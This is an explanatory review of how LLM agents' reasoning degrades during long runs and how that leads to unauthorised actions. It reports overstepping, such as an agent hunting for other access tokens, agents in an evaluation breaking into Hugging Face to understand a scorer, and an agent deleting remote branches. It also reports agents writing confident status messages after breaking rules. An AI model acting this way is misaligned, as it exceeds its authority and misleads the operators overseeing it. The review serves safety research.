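# Degraded reasoning in language-model agents: detection and the risk of unauthorised actions

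## What degraded reasoning and unauthorised action mean

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the results of the previous step, chooses an action and calls a tool to carry it out. Degraded reasoning is reasoning that is worse than the same model would produce at the same step if it had clean, complete text to work from and the service running it worked correctly. An unauthorised action is one that the agent executes, that its operator did not allow and that changes something outside the model. Either can occur without the other. The combination is hard to catch because the model can still write fluent text and valid tool calls when its reasoning is degraded, so the operator may see no warning before the action runs.

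The running example is a maintenance agent. Its operator tells it to delete data older than 90 days from a staging server, where the company tries out changes before customers see them, and never to touch production, the server that customers use. The two servers hold databases with similar names. The agent can list files, query databases and run delete commands, and the job takes several hundred steps. Nobody is attacking the system, and there is always a safe way to finish the job. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks of this kind. In one task the agent cleans up old records but must not purge them permanently; in another it may plan the rollback of a failed deployment but must wait for the release owner before changing live traffic.

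### The loop, the harness and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles the user's request and the standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. The model only writes text that names a command and never acts on the server directly.

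That other software is the harness. Usage of the term varies. Bolin calls the software the agent, while Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent Claude Code describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's view, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) focuses entirely on managing the model's view, and defines the harness's aim as supplying everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. No harness achieves that on every step of a long run, and each shortfall, such as a missing instruction or misleading leftover text, can degrade the model's reasoning.

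A model's context is the text it receives as input when it chooses its next action. Codex resends the whole history with every query, so a rule affects the model at a given step only if it is in the context or in the model's trained weights. The context window is the maximum size of the context in tokens (short pieces of text), and it has to hold both the prompt and the model's reply. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older history with a shorter stand-in, often a written summary, once the token count passes a threshold. If the summary leaves out the ban on touching production, the operator still considers the agent bound by it, but the ban is no longer in the model's context.

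### Where a constraint can live

A constraint is an operator's rule about what the agent must or must not do. It can be trained into the model, written in the system message or ordinary context, or enforced by permissions outside the model.

Training puts some rules into the model's weights, where compaction cannot remove them. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document had been part of training and later published the full text. OpenAI trains towards a comparable document, the Model Spec, which includes guidance on limiting side effects by minimising irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the objective and preferring reversible approaches. Training does not guarantee that a model will follow such rules.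 According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), training can lag behind the document or teach something that contradicts it, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Trained rules are also general, so they may make the maintenance agent wary of deletions, but the agent cannot learn from them which of two database names belongs to production.

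The system message holds instructions that the harness sends ahead of the conversation with every query. Models learn to give such instructions more weight than ordinary messages; Bolin lists the roles in descending priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex, for example, uses a developer message to describe which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for permission. Because the harness resends these instructions each time, they remain in place when the conversation is summarised. They are still only text, though, and the model can fail to follow them.

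Everything else the model reads, including the user's messages, file contents, tool outputs and notes from earlier sessions, is ordinary context. The production rule is part of this context if the operator mentions it only in chat, and Anthropic warns in its glossary that instructions given only in conversation may not survive compaction. Instructions in a CLAUDE.md file at the root of a project are more likely to persist, because Claude Code rereads the file from disk after compaction. Anthropic describes this file as context that Claude reads, without enforcement, though the person who writes it may mistake it for configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model chooses, Anthropic recommends that users set up a hook, a script that the harness runs before the tool call.

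Permissions sit outside the model. In Claude Code, the harness checks each tool call against deny rules, then rules that ask a person, then allow rules, and enforces the first match. A matching deny rule therefore blocks the call however badly the model is reasoning. But Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that a rule against reading a file stops the built-in file tools and recognised shell commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Issuing the maintenance agent credentials that the production server rejects is more reliable.

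### Degraded reasoning, and what resembles it

Suppose the maintenance agent deletes a database at step 300 without checking which server holds it. To find out whether its reasoning had degraded, an investigator reruns the step with the same model on a service known to be working, giving it only the original instructions and the relevant results. If the model now checks first, the reasoning at step 300 was degraded. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. The investigator therefore repeats the step many times with each context and compares how often the model checks first.

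Under this definition, the deletion counts as a degraded step even if a summary has dropped the production rule and the deletion follows sensibly from the text that remains. This is because the definition compares the step with what the model would have done with the complete context. In such a case, the harness is more at fault than the model.

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, define degradation by its symptoms instead. They classify an agent's steps as on track, looping (going over old ground), drifting (moving away from the task) or stuck. An observer can apply these labels while the run is still going, without a second run for comparison. But symptoms are better treated as evidence of degradation than as its definition, because the labels can flag an agent that hasn't degraded and miss one that has. Khan and Khan cite work in which models with 1.5 billion parameters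 fell into repetition on roughly 30% of challenging reasoning tasks. If a model loops just as often with a clean context, it has reached the limit of its ability and has not degraded. An agent that has lost a rule, meanwhile, may not loop, drift or get stuck. In the case studies of Ying and colleagues, agents that had lost a prohibition and then broken it kept writing confident status messages about the task.

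Ordinary errors on hard tasks also do not count as degraded reasoning under the same comparison. If the model misreads a complicated retention policy even when its context contains nothing else, a cleaner context will not help, and the operator needs a stronger model or a person.

Manipulation by an attacker is harder to distinguish from degradation, because the rerun gives the same result for both. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, file or tool output that the agent reads, and removing the planted text restores the agent's normal behaviour. The difference is that an attacker can study the defences and try again. Willison therefore treats accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database, as a separate safety problem from prompt injection, and worries more about injection. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI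 (2025) also distinguishes between harm from a model's own errors and harm it does by following harmful instructions.

Competent overreach involves no loss of reasoning. The agent understands the goal correctly and its context is in order, but it crosses a boundary because doing so helps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

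Anthropic divides the causes of dangerous actions differently, into overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. An honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test one, could come from degraded reasoning or from ordinary error. Only a rerun with a clean context could distinguish the two, and incident logs rarely include one. Restoring a lost rule helps an agent that would have obeyed it, but does much less for one that oversteps while the rule is still in its context. Blocking the action works whatever the cause, so Anthropic uses it as the defence against all four.

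### Unauthorised actions

Ying and colleagues define what they call loss of control entirely by its effect. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the operator authorises when the environment is in state s. A run contains a loss of control if, at some step, three things hold:

- the agent executes an action a that is not in A(s);
- the action changes the externally observable state;
- no prevention mechanism interrupts the change.

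An unauthorised action meets all three conditions. If the maintenance agent deletes a production table, the deletion meets them. If the agent only writes in its reasoning that production would be quicker to clear, it has not yet acted. If it issues the delete command and a permission rule blocks it, the command was outside the authorised set but changed nothing.

The definition excludes intentions because nobody can observe them directly. An auditor can check whether a table still exists, but can judge what the model intended only from text the model wrote about itself. The effect-based test also gives the same sequence of events the same label every time, which Ying and colleagues needed for a factorial experiment that varied urgency, visible rules and opportunity across 1,200 runs. The definition also excludes blocked attempts, in which the model failed but the harness stopped the action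 and no data needs restoring. Counting these together with completed actions would make a well-guarded agent look as dangerous as an unguarded one.

The drawback is that the headline figure omits near misses. Ying and colleagues therefore log them separately. In the factorial experiment, agents skipped a required check, confirmation or wait in 30.6% of runs, while 16.1% of runs ended in loss of control. Operators also have good reason to log near misses, because a rule that stopped one command may not match the next attempt.

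It is also unclear whether reading data meets the definition. An agent that opens a confidential production file and does nothing more has arguably changed no external state, although the operator may care a lot. Ying and colleagues do count a case in which an agent fetched a file from a registry outside its permitted resources.

In a simulation, the experimenters know exactly which actions are authorised, but operators usually leave some of this unstated. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Anthropic has its automated reviewer of agent actions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user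 says otherwise, so the reviewer will sometimes block a step the user would have welcomed.

Authorisation is also separate from harm. If the maintenance agent misjudges a date and deletes a staging table that its instructions covered, the deletion was authorised, though the loss may be painful. The agent acts without authority if it restarts a production service, even when the service comes back without trouble and no damage is done.

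### AUROC, calibration and overconfidence

Studies of degradation rely on scores. An agent may state its chance of success before a job, or a monitor may rate how suspect a step looks. Suppose the maintenance agent makes a prediction before each of five cleanup jobs:

| Job | Predicted chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | success |
| B | 0.90 | failure |
| C | 0.85 | success |
| D | 0.80 | success |
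| E | 0.70 | failure |

Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. Here the predictions average 0.84 and the agent succeeded on three of five jobs, or 0.60, so its overconfidence is 0.24.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If success is the positive case, three successes and two failures make six pairs. In four of them, the successful job had the higher prediction. In the other two, the agent gave job B, which failed, a higher prediction than jobs C and D, which succeeded. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67.

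A calibrated agent completes 80% of the jobs to which it gives 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Testing calibration takes many more than five jobs, but even five can show that it differs from ranking. Subtracting 0.24 from every prediction removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.67, because the order has not changed. Predicting 0.60 for every job matches the success rate exactly, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 and the operator learns nothing about which job to inspect. An operator needs calibration to decide whether to rely on a stated 90%, and good ranking to choose the worst few jobs when there isn't time to review them all.

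Reported detection scores need careful interpretation. Khan and Khan trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate degraded steps from sound ones in Gemma 4 E4B. Their best AUROC was 0.840, which means that the probe scored the degraded step higher in about 84 of 100 random pairs of one degraded and one sound step. But they had only 35 examples, with approximate labels, and 0.840 was the best result from the four layers they tried, which tends to overstate performance. They present the work as a feasibility study. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare degradation is. If 10 steps in 1,000 are degraded, an alarm that catches nine of them and goes off on 5% of the sound steps will raise about 50 false alarms.

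## How an agent's reasoning degrades during a run

The maintenance agent can reason well at the start of its job and badly by step 300, even though its model does not change. Either its context has changed, or the software that assembles the context and runs the model has failed. Reasoning can degrade in four ways, and several can occur in the same run.

| Route | What goes wrong in the input | What the operator may see |
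|---|---|---|
| Long input | The relevant facts sit among a growing mass of other text | Hedging, giving up or garbled text from some models, confident wrong answers from others |
| The agent's own mistakes | Earlier wrong results stay in the history | Often nothing, because a wrong result looks like a correct one |
| Loops and fixation | Failed attempts pile up | Repeated calls and re-read files, sometimes in varied wording |
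| Software faults | The harness cuts the history, or the service runs the model incorrectly | Sometimes only a longer run |

### Long input

Each tool call adds text to the context, most of it irrelevant to the next decision. As that text grows, models get worse at using facts that are still in the context. Hong, Troynikov and Huber measured this effect in 18 models, from families including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, in *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the retrieval-software company Chroma. Because longer tasks are usually also harder, they kept the question the same and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around the answer.

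In the main test, models had to answer a question using a sentence hidden in a long collection of essays or scientific papers. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models handled these less similar pairs well in short inputs, so the pairs were not too hard in themselves. Where the sentence appeared made no notable difference across the 11 positions tested.

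Accuracy fell further when the input included text that resembled the answer but didn't fit the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the researchers added sentences about advice from a college professor or a high-school classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the effect grew as the input got longer. The maintenance agent faces similar interference because its logs fill up with mentions of two databases that have similar names.

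Models failed in different ways under the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers. The researchers also asked questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, then repeated them with only the relevant extracts, about 300 tokens long. Every model did better on the extracts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it did. An operator who read only that reply would have no reason to doubt it. Thinking modes, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, raised scores on both versions, but models still scored higher on the extracts.

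Some failures were obvious. When asked to copy thousands of repeated words, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced runs of hyphens, and Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. But this task is artificial, and an agent querying databases may not give such a clear warning.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) studied newer models in a setting closer to real agent work. It tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5 as search agents on three benchmarks, with up to 100 turns per question. In short runs, the agents gave most of their wrong answers confidently. As runs grew longer, accuracy dropped sharply, and the agents increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer that they had described as uncertain in their reasoning. This happened long before the context window was full. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp,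 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs ended in one of these two ways, although it made an average of only 22 tool calls.

Hard questions also produce long runs, which could create the same pattern even if length itself did no harm. To check this, Xia and colleagues ran each question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model succeeded. Giving up and uncertain wrong answers were common among the failures even on questions the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

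The uncertain answers matter for monitoring because the doubt appears in the reasoning, while the answer looks definite. If a harness passes on only the answer, a monitor can't see the doubt. When an agent takes actions, the same doubt could appear in its reasoning before an ordinary-looking delete command.

Because a model's reasoning can get worse before its context window is full, *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the context window from a smaller effective window, beyond which the reasoning is no longer good enough. This is a reason for a harness to compact the history early, though compaction may lose the operator's rules.

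*AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply as agents' episodes grow longer, but finds that context length alone does not explain the failures. At the same total length, models did worse when the answer lay inside dense tool logs. They also struggled to keep track of facts that changed over many steps. The maintenance agent must track such facts as it empties one table after another.

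### The agent's own mistakes

Even a small error rate adds up over a long run. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy does so about 90% of the time. For a 300-step maintenance job, the chances fall to about 5% and 74%.

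Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps H an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of completing the whole run successfully (s), the agent can take about 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and about 693 if each is 99.9% accurate. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make the usable run much longer.

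The formula underestimates agents that repair their errors and overestimates agents whose accuracy falls during the run. Sinha and colleagues tested for such a fall by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tried were almost always right on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

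The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total. If the true total is 45 but the model has written 40, and the next word is worth 7, 47 counts as a correct update. An old mistake does not count again on later turns, so a fall in this score means the model is making new ones.

Accuracy fell as the run went on. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that length itself had an effect. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They propose that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and a history full of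 errors is likely to continue with more errors.

Larger models without a thinking mode, including Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also lost accuracy as the share of errors in it rose.

If the maintenance agent wrongly notes that a production database belongs to staging, it may later reason sensibly from that note and delete the database. Self-conditioning would also make the agent more likely to mislabel other databases that the note doesn't mention. Neither mistake will necessarily be visible in the agent's text. In the counting task, the models mostly wrote wrong totals in the correct format, as they did right ones.

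Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. In one test, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, calling a tool at each node to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of an 8-step chain in 87% of trials and a 16-step chain in 13%. If every step had the same independent chance of success, doubling the chain would square the success rate, giving about 76%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, whereas squaring gives 45%. These drops suggest that steps get less reliable as the run goes on, but the reported rates are consistent with only about 15 trials each, and all nine models in the study are old.

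Mittal's evidence against length as the cause is weaker. It comes from other tasks, in which success fell faster with each doubling of the steps when the history was shortened (a log-odds slope of -0.69, against -0.44 with the full history). Shortening the history also removed earlier reasoning that the model may have needed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Performance improved when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of their counting task, because that task does not depend on older turns. Mittal's forecasts for real benchmarks are also doubtful. At the stated reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula gives a success rate of about 2% over eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%.

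### Whether thinking models escape

Thinking models avoided self-conditioning in the counting task. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them. The models may also have approached each turn afresh because the history left out their thinking from earlier turns. Their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

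Prompting alone did not achieve the same result. Ordinary models told to reason step by step still made more mistakes after a history of errors. Telling Gemma 3 to recheck the total at every turn helped early on but used up its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

Thinking also failed to prevent a drop in performance on a different kind of task, in which instructions arrive over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had a simulated user reveal each of 600 complete instructions in pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average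 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated much like the others. Models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own premature answers. Laban and Hayashi suggest that the models later confused these invented details with the user's requirements. The reasoning models' responses were 33% longer on average, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions. This reliance on assumptions may explain why the results differed from those of the counting task, which left nothing to guess.

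Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. One success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse over multiple turns because they misread what the user wants, not because they lose capability. The drop still counts as degraded reasoning, since the same model does better with the same information in one clean message.

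The problem persists in newer models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five did worse when the information arrived in pieces. Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok's by 0.164, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues tested how far the models' own replies were responsible by taking finished conversations, replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, but many individual results changed. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Shorter context does not explain the gains, because in a subset of 264 conversations the improvement was almost the same whether the replacement text was short (0.069)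 or as long as the original replies (0.068).

The effect also depended on the task. Removing the earlier replies raised scores for writing function calls, the task closest to an agent's work, by 0.223. It lowered scores for writing code by 0.133, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work. An operator therefore cannot fix the problem by deleting everything the agent has written.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, and how recent a reply was barely predicted whether it mattered. The 63.7% probably overstates how often a single bad reply caused the failure, because the researchers had selected conversations that ended badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some improvements would have appeared by chance. When they repeated 60 of the largest effects,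 17 did not give the same kind of result in all three runs.

### Loops and fixation

A looping agent repeats what it has already done, while a fixated one keeps relying on an assumption or pursuing a goal that the evidence no longer supports. Both problems can begin with a single mistake that the agent's history then reinforces.

Khan and Khan summarise research by Pipis and colleagues that identifies two causes of looping in reasoning models. During training, models learn to repeat an easy action more readily than they learn to take a difficult one that makes progress. The maintenance agent, for example, can retry a failed query more easily than it can work out why the query failed. The models' transformer architecture also tends to produce errors that are correlated over time, so an agent that returns to the same problem is liable to make the same wrong choice. Small models trained to imitate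 a larger one looped significantly more often than the larger model.

Loops can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The agents still had the information they needed in the context window, but failed mainly because they lost track of the original objective and got stuck in loops. In a separate study, logs showed software-engineering agents re-reading files, repeating failed tool calls and writing redundant summaries. Each repetition also adds text to the context, which worsens the problem of long input.

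Sinha and colleagues examined failures that other researchers had annotated and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of those on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In ALFWorld, an agent's early memory note left out which objects it had visited, and its later notes repeated the omission. The percentages are rough because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement.

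A history of failed attempts can also make an agent stop too soon. Xia and colleagues used a model to label each step of a search as struggling if the agent was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps generally ended more often with the agent giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. Longer runs also generally ended this way more often than shorter runs with a similar share of struggling steps, so length and failed attempts each appear to contribute.

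Telling the agents to keep searching had almost no effect. After up to two such prompts, the share of GLM-4.7 runs on BrowseComp that ended in one of these two ways went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Having the harness summarise the history each time it passed a set length worked much better. Qwen3.5's share fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. Removing the record of failure made the agents persist, but average tool calls rose from 22 to 58, and 38% of the runs now reached a limit without producing any answer.

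Of the four routes, looping is the easiest to see when an agent keeps sending the same command. It is harder to see when the agent rewords the same idea each time, and Khan and Khan warn that operators may mistake continued output for productive work.

### Faults in the service and the harness

The software around the model, or harness, can degrade an agent's reasoning even if the model and the operator's instructions are sound. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, gives an example from one training campaign. The harness was meant to summarise long histories, but the summary length it requested did not match the space available. As a result, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history instead.

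The system kept producing runs and rewards while the agents repeated work they had already finished. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. An agent in this position may reason sensibly about the fragment it has left, so reading its latest messages would not necessarily reveal the fault. The evidence was in the failed summaries and the repeated work.

Agents may take more turns because they are doing useful extra work, because the training rewards repetition or because they have lost their history, so a rise in turns was not enough to identify the cause. *T1* advises checking what information the agent retains after each compaction before changing the reward. A penalty for long runs would have pushed the agents to finish sooner without restoring the missing information.

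Faults in the service that runs the model are harder to confirm, because results vary even when the service works properly. Laban and Hayashi set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for both the model and the simulated user. Good and bad runs still differed by around 30 percentage points in conversations that revealed the task in pieces. One bad run followed by one good one is therefore weak evidence that a service was faulty and has recovered. The operator needs many runs here too, and a failure rate from a period when the service worked properly to compare them with.

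Garbled text can come from a long context as well as from a broken service. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced hyphens and Qwen3-8B produced beach plans as the copying task grew longer. An operator who sees such output should retry the step with a short context before concluding that the service is broken.

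## Whether models notice that their own output has gone wrong

If an agent could tell that one of its own steps had gone wrong, it could stop before acting on it. The wrong totals and false notes described in the previous section did damage partly because the models kept working from them. Natural mistakes are a poor test of whether a model can notice its own errors, because researchers rarely know exactly which step went wrong or what the model would otherwise have written. They therefore insert errors into the model's text or its internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and check whether the model reacts.

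If someone edits the maintenance agent's reasoning to say, wrongly, that a production database is on the staging server, the agent may become less certain about its next words but make no comment. Or it may write that the line looks wrong, or even that someone has changed its reasoning. When nobody prompts models to look for a fault, their predictions often shift, but they remark on the fault much less often, and correctly explain its cause even less often.

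### Edits to the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the chains of thought of GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 200 questions from the broader test MMLU-Pro, and 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The researchers used six kinds of edit:

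- inserting one irrelevant step, a sentence about the Amazon rainforest and the climate;
- deleting one step;
- deleting the second half of the reasoning;
- paraphrasing one step;
- paraphrasing all of the reasoning;
- replacing it with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

In the detection tests, half the chains contained an edit, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers warned the model that someone might have changed its reasoning and asked whether anyone had. Accuracy was only modestly above chance, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro were no better than guessing. The models did better at spotting the rainforest sentence, and better on AIME than on the other two tests.

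The samples were too small to rule out a weak ability to notice when output has gone wrong. Napa and colleagues ran each question once, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points for 200 questions and about 18 points for the 30 AIME problems. But an ability strong enough for an operator to rely on would have shown up.

Without the warning, detection was at chance. The models did not comment on anything odd in these early runs, which covered the deleted half and the wholesale replacement, and the researchers did not pursue the condition further. A working agent gets no such warning, so these few runs resemble its situation more closely than the main results do.

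To stop before it acts, an agent would also have to notice the fault while it is still reasoning. Napa and colleagues tested this by editing the first half of a chain of reasoning and letting the model continue. For edits used in both tests, models were mostly about as accurate at detecting them as they were after the reasoning had finished, or less accurate. The researchers suggest that models may follow an instruction to report edits less reliably inside their reasoning than in a final answer.

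To test whether models judge their own reasoning more accurately than another model's, Napa and colleagues gave each model another model's reasoning, with and without edits. On MMLU-Pro, no model's accuracy differed significantly between the two. They conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. If so, the maintenance agent has no special advantage over a different model that reads the same text.

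In a further test, the researchers told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, the models located the irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 89.5% (Qwen3) of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits. Insertions were probably easier to find because the inserted sentence, about the rainforest, was so clearly unrelated to the exam question. In a separate detection test, the researchers inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, and accuracy fell well below chance.

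When the models detected a change, they relied on inconsistencies in the text. Kimi K2.5 noticed a missing step because the reasoning discussed options A to G and then jumped to I. It noticed a paraphrased step because every other option used the same stock phrase. Qwen3 noticed that a replacement chain had swapped the labels of the answer options. In the maintenance agent's notes, a false line about which server holds a database might be on topic, in the agent's usual style and consistent with the lines around it, and so offer none of these clues.

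Agents may more easily notice edits that conflict with their instructions. Napa and colleagues summarise earlier informal experiments in which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice those that contradicted instructions or affected decisions. On that evidence, an agent that still has the production ban in its context is more likely to notice an inserted instruction to delete production than an incorrect server name for a database.

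### Replacing a word as the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them, without telling them to expect interference. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. The test covered 19 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with roughly 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions, once with each of 101 substitute words, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

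Cetoli measured the effect on the models' predictions in two ways. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the token it writes, x, is

s = -ln p(x)

A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.69. The unit is the nat, which comes from using the natural logarithm. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might write, weighted by their probabilities:

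H = -Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Suppose the maintenance agent is about to name a server and gives three candidates probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which is an entropy of about 0.38 nats. If an odd word earlier in the sentence changes the probabilities to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the entropy rises to about 1.03 nats. The agent may still write the same name, so a reader of the text would not see that it had become less certain.

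In one trial, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered that a week has seven days and began another sentence with "the". The software replaced that word with "Rowboat" and let the model continue. Qwen then added in brackets that it had meant to say "That's all!" and apologised for its mistake.

For each trial, the benchmark averages the surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement and subtracts the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. It leaves out the replacement because the model did not generate it. Three other language models then judge the reply by majority vote. In the rowboat trial, they found that Qwen had flagged the odd word and given the right answer, but not that it had recognised the substitution.

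Surprisal and entropy rose on average in all 19 models, but what the models wrote varied widely:

| Model | Replies that flag the odd word | Replies that derail | Rise in surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 82% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 97% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 79% | 0.06 |

A reply counts as derailed if it becomes incoherent or repetitive, or keeps returning to the out-of-place word. Between 12% and 48% of replies, depending on the model, still gave the correct answer. Fewer than 0.1% of all judged replies mentioned that a word had been replaced, and the rate did not exceed 1.3% for any model.

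A rise of 0.54 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to its own next token fell to about 58% of its usual level. The models with the largest rises were not the ones that flagged most often, and across all 19 models the correlation between the rise in surprisal and the flagging rate is about -0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Having a thinking mode did not consistently predict flagging either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B flagged more often than the model it was built on (42% against 33%), but Qwen2.5-14B, which has no thinking mode, flagged as often as any model in the test.

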